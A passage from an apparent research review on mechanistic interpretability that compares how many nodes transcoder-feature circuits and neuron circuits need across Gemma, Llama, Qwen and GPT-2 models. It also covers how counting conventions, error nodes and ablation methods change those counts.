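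These are some of the shares two thirds of the way through each model, with the threshold at 0.6:

| Model | Features in the layer's dictionary | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
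| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. In the Gemma family, their share of the dictionary rises with model size because larger models have more neurons but the dictionaries stay the same width.

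The percentages depend on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. "About half" is therefore a fair summary for late layers, though it doesn't hold for every transcoder.

Similar weights don't guarantee similar activations, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a neuron's activation predicts when its matching feature fires. On Gemma 3 4B, the median AUROC was 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The prediction was much worse for pairs whose decoders matched but whose encoders didn't, which is a good reason to require both to match.

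However, neuron features differ somewhat from their neurons. In layer 22 of the same model, the typical neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the contexts that activate the neuron. The dictionary often has more than one feature per neuron, usually one for each sign and occasionally a duplicate.

A transcoder is trained to predict the sum of the neurons' outputs, so it makes sense that it would find neurons. *Sparse Transformer* tested this in a model designed so that only a few neurons are active at each token, so the correct decomposition is known. The transcoder's decoder vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true neuron vectors than those of an SAE trained on the same layer's output.

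An earlier comparison appears to show much less overlap. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, matched a transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, while 66% had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron. Near-copies of neurons could still account for a much larger share of activations elsewhere, because this comparison used a stricter threshold, looked at a layer in the middle of the model, and counted features in the dictionary rather than activations.

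### Neuron features in attribution graphs

For circuit size, neuron features' share of the nodes that survive pruning matters more than their share of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured their share of surviving nodes for nine of the transcoders, using up to 200 attribution graphs each. The prompts were 8 to 20 tokens long, and the model's most likely next token was correct for each one. They kept the 10, 25 or 100 most influential features at each token and counted how many were neuron features at the 0.6 threshold.

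With 25 features per token, the percentages of neuron features in each third of the layers were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 29 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | 30 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 34 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 16 | 38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27 | 54 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22 | 63 | 53 |

In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, where they made up about 38%. Stricter pruning barely changed this share for most models, so these neuron features aren't just frequent features with little influence. In the early layers, neuron features never made up more than 33% of the nodes, and their share usually fell with stricter pruning.

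For most of the Gemma transcoders, the late-layer share was highest at the one or two tokens just before the token where the model makes its prediction, and lower further back in the prompt. A circuit will therefore contain many neuron features if it is concentrated in late layers near the end of the prompt, and few if much of it is in early layers at the early words.

### Neurons and features at equal sparsity

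Researchers use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to measure how accurately a replacement model rebuilds each layer's output. To measure how closely its predictions match the original model's, they use the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

If we simply keep the top $k$ neurons, both measures are poor. On Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. This agrees with the 2025 result of Ameisen and colleagues, who found thresholded neurons clearly inferior to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output:

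$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, W_{\text{down}}\, a_{\text{top-}k} + b$$

The map adds no nodes, because we can multiply the two matrices into a single new down projection. With this correction, the neurons' KL divergence dropped below the transcoders', although the neurons' FVU remained higher. This held across the models tested. Also adding a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output improved the FVU but not the KL divergence.

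So some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the linear map's training objective included the KL divergence itself, while the paper describes no equivalent tuning for the public transcoders. A short round of the same training might improve them too. Still, the result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer and token carry enough information to predict the model's output well.

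Neurons do less well on replacement scores. When Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 30 prompts, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, the range that people use in practice. TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features per token, did not score higher than the neurons. The score is 1 when all neurons are included, so the Gemma Scope transcoders have an advantage only when the graph has to be sparse, which is also when circuit size matters.

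This is the most direct evidence that transcoder graphs can be smaller than neuron graphs at the same score, though the results appear only as curves, without a size ratio. It also shows that the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. Arora and colleagues' objection to the 2025 baseline applies here too, because the pruned MLP also selects neurons by activation. The objection is weaker here because the pruned MLP keeps neurons with strong negative activations.

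KL divergence and replacement scores can rank transcoders in opposite orders. On Gemma 3 4B, a TopK transcoder with 32 active features had a KL divergence of 1.29. The smaller Gemma Scope transcoder, with 47 active features, had a worse KL divergence of 4.59 but better replacement scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, like the FVU.

### Are neurons good enough as features?

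Ye and colleagues had already asked whether neurons could pass the tests that researchers use for SAEs. They kept the ten largest neuron activations in a layer, treated each neuron as a feature, and ran SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse dictionaries. These are some of their scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Top 10 neurons | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
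| How well a text description predicts activations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Classifying text from a few units | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The neurons were about as easy to describe as the learned features. They did worse at classifying text, though their score rose to 0.83 when all the neurons stayed active. One of the researchers rated 50 units of each kind without knowing their source, and judged 18 thresholded neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features interpretable.

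But ten neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so these results are much stronger evidence that individual neurons are interpretable than that ten of them could replace a layer. Ye and colleagues describe their rule as keeping the largest signed values. In a gated model, this would drop strong negative activations and make the neurons look worse.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better on classification when both signs and all neurons were available. They trained a simple classifier on one unit at a time for 113 tasks, such as recognising sentiment or toxicity. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron beat the best feature of a 131,000-feature transcoder on 80 tasks, lost on 15 and tied on 18. Neurons also had the higher average in every other model tested. So if a task needs one common concept, a single neuron is often at least as informative as a single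 feature.

### Do the other features correspond to anything?

If the remaining features were arbitrary, a smaller feature circuit might just be a compact description of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in three ways, mostly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

One test was to train the same transcoder again from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B recurred in this way. For the transcoders, a feature counted as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine above 0.7 to those of some feature in the other run. With TopK transcoders the results were:

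| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recurred at each of these widths. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. Widening the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 recurring features.

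The result was very different for transcoders that use JumpReLU, the activation function in Gemma Scope. In one with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features didn't match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this result but don't explain it. The result means their broader claim, that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, doesn't hold for recurrence in every kind of transcoder. Paulo and Belrose had likewise found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than another kind of SAE did.

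Features that fail to recur across training runs may also still capture something consistent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. Features that almost never recurred had little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. One explanation is that a concept can occupy several dimensions, and each run divides those dimensions among features differently. Such features could still reduce the number of nodes in a circuit, but the exact number would then depend partly on the training seed.

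Another test looked at how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The matrix of these responses is the layer's Jacobian. For a transcoder it is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder of feature $f$. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the cosine similarity between this matrix and the Jacobian of the real MLP. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored only about 0.05. In late layers, the top $k$ neurons usually scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

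The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron has an advantage when we score features individually. That doesn't explain the other features' low combined score, because their sum could match the MLP even if no single feature matched a neuron. But the test covers only small changes, and removing a feature from a circuit is a large one. The paper doesn't test whether the transcoder predicts the effects of such interventions.

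The last test compared features' encoders with their random starting weights. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of features that matched a neuron ended up almost orthogonal to their starting directions. Other features kept a median cosine of 0.48 to theirs, so part of their encoder direction is left over from the initialisation. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron, which is another reason not to generalise from TopK dictionaries.

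The number of neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders at neuron directions with some noise added, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, while reconstruction error hardly changed. Transcoders that overlap with neurons to quite different degrees can therefore reproduce the same layer's output about equally well, so a count of neuron features reflects both the transcoder and the model.

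Comparing weights can also miss a correspondence. In a simpler experiment, the same researchers trained a gated MLP with 2,560 neurons to copy a Gemma layer with 10,240. About 9% of the original neurons had a counterpart with similar weights. Another 7% had no such counterpart, but the smaller layer's output still distinguished the tokens on which they were strongly active, because several of its neurons together pushed the output in the right direction. Some of a transcoder's other features may likewise combine to reproduce neurons.

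### Word pairs and the colour red

Features have a clear advantage over neurons for rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the single unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for Gemma Scope features, but in almost none for neurons.

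Groups of neurons can still detect word pairs. In the first layer, the average AUROC was 0.891 for one neuron, 0.991 for eight neurons and 0.988 for one feature, and in each of the six layers eight neurons did at least slightly better than one feature. The paper doesn't give the figure for each number in between, so matching one feature on this task takes somewhere between two and eight neurons. Features therefore meaningfully reduce the number of nodes needed to detect a word pair, though detection is only one step of a computation that uses the pair.

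The answer also depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a matching feature for only 2.6% of the word pairs, while a version trained so that small parts of the dictionary also work on their own had one for 21.7%. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the model's own neurons included a match for 20.1% of the pairs. Mixture-of-experts models have far more neurons per layer than most dense models of a similar size, so they may need dictionaries less.

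Later layers can also have features that combine neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none represents only that colour. One fires on "red" and "transparent", one on colours in general, and one on similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has a feature that fires specifically on "red", and its decoder is close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

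$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. However, the pruned graph contains three such "red" features, so at this layer three features replace three main neurons. The features make the circuit easier to read but not noticeably smaller.

### Consequences for circuit size

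Suppose a feature circuit has 100 nodes in late layers, and 60 of them are neuron features. We can replace each of these 60 with its neuron without adding nodes. If each of the other 40 stands for three neurons, the neuron circuit needs $60 + 40 \times 3 = 180$ nodes. In early layers, where perhaps 15 of 100 nodes are neuron features, it would need $15 + 85 \times 3 = 270$. These totals are upper limits under that assumption, because different features can share neurons, as they do for "red". For the late-layer neuron circuit to be ten times as large as the feature circuit, each of the other 40 features would have to replace more than 20 neurons.

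This helps explain why Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for verb agreement about as small as feature circuits, since many of their highest-scoring neurons were in late layers, where neuron features are most common. It can't be the whole explanation, because the feature circuits used SAE features, which overlap less with neurons than transcoder features do. In an SAE that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on an MLP's output, only 19.2% of activations came from features that resembled a neuron, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5.

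Sometimes a circuit contains more features than neurons. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18 that write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to three transcoders and found 48 to 87 features, depending on the transcoder. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%, while removing the contributions of the 87 features lowered it to 30.6%. The rule selects units by where they write, regardless of how large their effect is, and 24 of the 87 features had no noticeable effect on their own. Selecting features by their effect would probably require fewer, but a dictionary that splits neurons into several features can still make a circuit larger.

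For whole graphs, the closest comparison uses 100 questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, built one graph from transcoder features and another from neurons for each prompt in Gemma-2-2B, and had a language model group the nodes by concept:

| | Nodes per graph | Nodes placed in a group | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
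| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |

The neuron graphs were more than three times as large, but only because Patel and colleagues chose to keep up to 150 neurons so that the numbers of grouped nodes would be similar. The researchers didn't match the graphs on faithfulness or replacement score. The table therefore shows that people may have to look through more neurons to find about the same number of meaningful nodes, but it doesn't show that the model needs more neurons to answer. The neuron graphs also missed some concepts. For the question about Burlington, only the feature graph had a group for Vermont.

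Cross-layer transcoders have more potential for a real saving in nodes, since one feature can replace neurons in several layers. In two open dictionaries, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more closely a feature matched a neuron, the less of its output it wrote to later layers. Among features in late layers, those that resembled neurons wrote about half of their output to later layers, measured by squared weight, compared with more than 80% for most others. The features that could save the most nodes are therefore the least like neurons. The researchers didn't establish whether such features in these two dictionaries reflect how the original model computes its output.

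## What should count as one node, and what runs uncounted?

A node count gives equal weight to components of very different sizes. At each token, a feature has one value, while an attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 and an error node in Pythia-70M has 512. Every experiment also runs part of the model without counting it. This matters little when comparing two curves from the same experiment, but it makes node counts from different experiments hard to compare.

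### Twenty-six attention heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the name that still gets attention. The circuit includes backup heads, which take over the copying when the usual heads are ablated, and a few heads that lower the score of the right answer.

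To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues set all the other heads to their average values on similar sentences with three unrelated names. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit reached 87% of it. They didn't subtract the score of an empty circuit, but that score should be close to zero because the averages carry no information about which name is right. So the 87% is roughly comparable to a faithfulness of 0.87.

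A circuit of 26 attention heads has far fewer nodes than most feature circuits, but each node is much bigger. Each head carries 64 numbers, so the 26 heads together carry 26 × 64 = 1,664.

Most heads also have more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention layers of GPT-2 small and examined the ten features most closely tied to each head. Only 14 of the 144 heads seemed to have a single job, so they estimate that about 90% have at least two. Head 10.2, a backup head in the indirect-object circuit, also copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. Finding this head in a circuit doesn't show which of its jobs matters there.

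### The same task with other units

The number of heads also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues tried a circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, and it came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) replaces the outputs of heads at the last token with their outputs on another input, and finds that three heads are enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, while no pair scores above 0.466. But replacing a few values in a working model is an easier test than running the circuit with all the other heads ablated.

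Finer units give much larger counts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained a mask that can remove whole layers, single heads or individual entries of a vector in the same run. Removed units take the values they have on a sentence with a different answer. On the indirect-object task, the remaining circuit preferred the right name 95.8% of the time. We can count that one circuit in two ways:

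| Unit | Number in the circuit |
|---|---|
| *Coarse count* | |
| Attention heads | 34 |
| MLP layers | 6 |
| *Fine count* | |
| Entries inside the attention heads | 1,421 |
| MLP neurons | 9,735 |
| MLP output coordinates | 3,699 |

The circuit has 40 nodes on the coarse count and 14,855 on the fine one. The fine count is probably far from the minimum, because training rewarded pruning at every level, not only among the smallest units. It also includes both the neurons and the output coordinates of the same MLP layers. But the coarse count doesn't show how much of each component the circuit uses. The mask removed about a third of the 2,176 entries in the 34 heads.

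A tool's default settings can determine what counts as a node without the user noticing. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, can score whole components or single neurons. By default, its neuron-level scores for an MLP use a vector as wide as the residual stream, and users have to change a setting to score the hidden activations instead. Arora and colleagues found a 100-fold difference in circuit size between output coordinates and MLP neurons, so this setting could affect circuit size more than the choice between neurons and features does.

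The evidence for features on this task is patchier. Some heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but Wang and colleagues left open what that signal represented. Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to investigate. Three features in layer 5 had a notable effect on the answer when ablated, and all three respond to whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

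They then checked this without the SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from a sentence that had different names and extra text but the same name order around "and". This kept 93% of the logit difference. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. So the three features described the signal more precisely than the heads had, but they cover only one step of the task.

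*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces SAE features from input to output on single prompts of this kind and finds groups of features that match the known groups of heads, including those that copy the name. *SAGE* (2024) edits features to change what the model treats as the subject or as the order of the names. With two SAEs, however, editing even 16 features often had no significant effect on the prediction, whereas over 90% of edits succeeded with a dictionary built from labelled examples. The task therefore has directions that allow small edits, but these SAEs had not found them cleanly.

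No one seems to have published a count of how many features it takes to match the faithfulness of the 26 heads, so we can't say from this task whether features or heads give the smaller circuit, however much we decide a head should count.

### Error nodes

Like an attention head, an error node counts as one node but holds many numbers, and it is harder to interpret than a head. In Pythia-70M, each error node holds 512 numbers, so three hold 1,536. Marks and colleagues compared about 100 feature nodes with a neuron circuit of 1,500 output coordinates. A feature circuit with 97 features and three error nodes would carry more numbers than that neuron circuit, and most of them would be uninterpreted.

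Counting each error node as 512 nodes would be too harsh, though. The error accounts for only 1% to 15% of the variance of its vector, and later layers may use a single direction in it. If a better dictionary had a feature for that direction, one node would be enough. The right number is between 1 and 512, and we can't tell where until someone works out what the error contains. Marks and colleagues found that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, which suggests that some errors are features the dictionary missed.

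Follow-up experiments on Gemma-2-2B looked at what the errors do in its circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Influential error nodes in the residual stream form a chain at the last token, mostly feeding into one another. Around layer 17, they start to feed into SAE features, including one for plural subjects. When researchers ablated nearly all of these errors at the last token, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring 25 features in layer 18 to their values in the intact model then raised it to about 0.6, and including features from layer 19 raised it to about 0.8.

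So the errors seem to carry information that the dictionaries only capture a few layers later. A circuit may still need error nodes, because the restored values came from the intact model, where the errors had already contributed to them. Without error nodes, the circuit would need some other way to compute those values.

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Tracing stops there, so the graph omits whatever produced the error. A graph can look small because several of its paths end early at error nodes.

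It would be clearer to count features and errors separately, for example as 90 features and 10 errors, than to report 100 nodes or leave the errors out. Leaving them out limits how faithful the circuit can be.

### Parts of the model that run uncounted

Each experiment ablates only the kind of unit it studies. The other parts of the model keep working and add nothing to the circuit's size:

| Circuit | What counts as a node | What runs uncounted |
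|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small | Attention heads | All MLP layers, embeddings, normalisation |
| SAE feature circuits in Pythia-70M | Features and errors from attention, MLPs and the residual stream | Embeddings and the first two of six layers, during the faithfulness test |
| Cross-layer transcoder graphs | Features, errors, input tokens and output tokens | Attention patterns and normalisation factors, fixed at their original values |
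| MLP neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | All attention heads, embeddings, normalisation |

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could usually do the indirect-object task without any single MLP layer after the first, but not with all of them removed. Haider and colleagues' circuit kept six MLP layers. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit for the attention part of the computation, and they depend on a dozen MLP layers that could contain thousands of relevant neurons.

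Cross-layer transcoder graphs show what information an attention head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect this is because it mainly affects where the heads attend. If they are right, a graph that explained the attention patterns would need more nodes.

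In the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, attention keeps running because their definition of a circuit ablates only units of the kind being studied. Attention also runs in the empty circuit, so the faithfulness formula subtracts whatever attention achieves alone. But the neurons can still depend on information moved by attention heads, and the node count leaves out those heads. In "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with "secretaries", but the model predicts it at "cars". MLP neurons work on one token at a time, so at least one head has to move the information from "secretaries" to "cars".

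We don't know how many nodes these heads would add. Yao and colleagues found that a single head carried most of the signal for a similar sentence structure in Pythia-1b. Haider and colleagues pruned 91% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B for the indirect-object task, leaving about 92 of 1,024. Verb agreement is probably simpler than that task, but even a few dozen heads would add noticeably to 200 neurons.

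The 200 neurons in Llama and the roughly 100 feature nodes in Pythia-70M cover different parts of their models, because only the feature circuits include nodes for attention outputs.

### Counting by position

A unit that matters at three tokens can count as three nodes or as one. Researchers who count by position keep or ablate the unit separately at each token, while those who pool positions keep or ablate it at all tokens together.

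The circuit's share of the model depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues describe them as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, which implies about 2,400 pairs. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) studies the same task at four positions (the indirect object, the two occurrences of the subject and the last token), which gives 144 × 4 = 576 candidates, of which 26 would be 4.5%.

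Pooling can also change the number of nodes, by more for some kinds of unit than others. A feature that fires at one token counts as one node either way, while a unit that matters at every token of a six-token prompt goes from six nodes to one. Pooling therefore reduces the count more for neurons and output coordinates, which are usually active at many tokens, than for features, which usually aren't. In the one neuron circuit with a published breakdown by token, however, pooling would reduce the count by only 9%, because the top 100 nodes for "The secretaries near the cars" come from 91 neurons.

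A pooled circuit also keeps more of the model for each node. If a feature matters at the subject, a pooled circuit keeps it at every other token too, where it may help or hurt. So we can't get the faithfulness curve for pooled nodes by relabelling the horizontal axis of the curve for unpooled ones.

Marks and colleagues used both conventions. They counted by position in the agreement sentences, because words in the same position play the same role in each sentence. Positions have no fixed roles in the biographies used for their profession classifier, so there they summed each feature's effects over all tokens. The 55 features they removed from the classifier are therefore pooled nodes, unlike the 100 nodes in the agreement circuits. If they had counted by position, each pooled feature could have been dozens of nodes in a long biography.

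### Counting by group

Merging nodes into groups can reduce the count much more. In the diagram for "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues put similar features into one box, such as those that promote words beginning with a particular letter. Arora and colleagues narrowed the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit to 23 that they could describe well, then to six groups, and any of these three numbers could be reported as the circuit's size.

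Going from 257 neurons to 23 could lower faithfulness because it removes neurons, whereas grouping those 23 into 6 changes only their labels. The number of groups depends on how broadly the researcher defines them.

An attention head is also a group, since it bundles 64 numbers, but the model's architecture fixes which numbers belong to it. An error node bundles whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. So circuits of heads, circuits with error nodes and diagrams with merged features all have low node counts partly because each group counts as one node. To compare them fairly with neuron circuits, we would have to split the groups or group the neurons too.

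### A correction for dictionary size

Features have another advantage in a node count, because they come from a much larger pool. With hundreds of thousands of features to choose from, it is easier to find one that fits the task exactly. One way to correct for this is to ask how much information it takes to say which nodes are in the circuit. Choosing $k$ nodes from a pool of $N$ takes

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

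where the binomial coefficient is the number of possible circuits of that size.

Pythia-70M has 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, or 622,592 features. If we ignore positions, specifying which 100 of them are in a circuit takes about 1,400 bits. The 19 vectors that the dictionaries decompose have 19 × 512 = 9,728 coordinates, including those of the embeddings, and specifying 1,500 of these takes about 6,000 bits. The feature circuit therefore has 15 times fewer nodes than the neuron circuit, but takes only about 4 times fewer bits to specify. Each feature takes 14 bits and each coordinate only 4, because there are far more features to choose from and the neuron circuit includes 15% of all coordinates.

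This is an illustration, and the answer changes with the pool:

| Pool | 100 features | 1,500 coordinates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, ignoring positions | 1,400 bits | 6,030 bits | 4.3-fold |
| All units at each of six tokens | 1,660 bits | 10,050 bits | 6.1-fold |
| Only the 1,860 features active on a typical token, against all coordinates | 560 bits | 6,030 bits | 10.8-fold |

The second row fits the original counts better because Marks and colleagues counted by position, though the prompts vary in length. The third row assumes that the reader can run the dictionaries on the input to see which features are active, and so doesn't have to rule out the inactive ones. This row favors features, because a circuit for many sentences has to draw on more features than are active at one token. Features still need less information in all three rows, but the saving is smaller than 15-fold.

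When the node counts are equal, correcting for the number of candidate nodes favours neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons per token, and the dictionaries for its MLP outputs have 32,768 features in each of 32 layers, or 1,048,576 in total. Specifying which 200 neurons are in a circuit takes about 2,520 bits, and specifying 200 features takes about 2,750. This 9% difference matters little, because the circuit sizes in Arora and colleagues' curves are only roughly equal.

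By the same formula, doubling the number of features in a dictionary adds about one bit per node, so for a circuit of 100 nodes it reduces the total number of bits only if it removes more than about 7% of the nodes.

These figures cover only the names of the nodes. Someone who has the model but not the dictionaries also needs the vectors that define the features. In Pythia-70M, each feature has an encoder and a decoder of 512 numbers each, so 100 features need 102,400 numbers, or about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits per number. The neuron circuit needs no extra vectors, because its units are already in the model. The 19 dictionaries have roughly 640 million weights in total, about nine times as many as Pythia-70M, and training them takes additional compute.

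Researchers can reuse a dictionary for every behaviour they study, so the bits needed to store it shouldn't all be counted against one circuit. But each circuit saves only about 4,600 bits, so it would take around two million circuits to offset the storage of these dictionaries, which makes them an inefficient way to compress a description of the model.

The formula also ignores how much computation each node contains. It measures only how many bits it takes to specify which nodes are in the circuit. Choosing 26 heads out of 144 takes only about 95 bits, so the head circuit looks far simpler than any of the others.

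### Counting for a human reader

Researchers usually train dictionaries to help people understand the model, however, not to save storage, and there is a good case for using the plain node count for that purpose. To learn what a feature does, a person looks at the text that activates it, which takes no longer with a dictionary of 600,000 features than with one of 10,000. Inspecting 100 features instead of 1,500 coordinates therefore reduces the reader's work by the full factor of 15.

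Pooling positions makes sense for this purpose, because a feature that matters at three tokens needs only one description. The time each node takes to understand also matters. Kissane and colleagues looked at ten features to describe one head, so at that rate 26 heads would take 260 features. Neurons may take more work than features, since the neurons in Marks and colleagues' circuits were rated much less interpretable. But those neurons were output coordinates, so we can't infer from the ratings how MLP neurons would compare.

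Even pruned feature circuits are often too large to read node by node, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive tool for following the main paths. If a circuit of 200 neurons and one of 200 features are equally faithful, the effort of reading each depends on how easily its nodes can be described and grouped, which the node count doesn't measure. Any such count should list error nodes separately, because a reader can't inspect them.

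## Does the answer change with the metric, the ablation or the search method?

The answer does change with these choices, and sometimes it reverses. Most choices in a faithfulness test change the node counts for features and neurons alike, so they matter little when an experiment treats both in the same way. A few can favour one kind of node, most importantly the level of faithfulness at which researchers compare circuits and the method they use to rank the nodes.

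### Curves that cross

Suppose researchers plot faithfulness curves for two kinds of node, A and B, on the same task and get these invented results:

| Faithfulness | Nodes needed with A | Nodes needed with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 400 |

A's circuit is a quarter the size of the other circuit at a faithfulness of 0.5 and five times its size at 0.9. If faithfulness rises linearly with the logarithm of circuit size between these points, the curves cross at about 170 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.69. A paper that reported only one of the two ratios would be accurate but would mislead readers about the other faithfulness level.

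Reconstruction errors limit how faithful feature circuits without error nodes can get, while neuron circuits have no such limit. If the faithfulness target is above that limit, only neuron circuits can reach it, even if feature circuits need far fewer nodes to reach 0.5.

The factors of 15 and 100 from Marks and colleagues apply to circuits that recover roughly half of the behaviour, and we can't assume they hold at a faithfulness of 0.9. But Arora and colleagues later found a 100-fold difference between MLP neurons and output coordinates at similar faithfulness, so the target level doesn't explain that difference.

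### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

Ablation usually replaces a node's activation with zero, its mean or its value on a counterfactual input (one that calls for a different answer). Any of these replacements can produce activations that the model would never compute on real text.

Zero is the simplest ablation value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. It suits features better than neurons because features are usually zero anyway. Even so, MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave the smallest circuits with unpaired sentences and zero ablation.

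The mean is usually closer to a node's normal range, but it can be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is +2 after every plural subject and −2 after every singular one has a mean of 0. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections to mean ablation from earlier work: it can push the model outside its usual activations, affect the score unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may depend on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs, was much harder to satisfy, even in part. Mean ablation also gave more complete circuits than activation patching.

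An advantage of counterfactual values is that the model computes each of them on some input, but their combination can still be unusual. Suppose all normal activations of a two-coordinate vector lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two inputs give $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$. Patching the second coordinate from the second input into the first gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, which has a length of about 1.27 and lies outside the normal region. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple geometric setting that patching coordinates must produce such vectors, given enough pairs of inputs.

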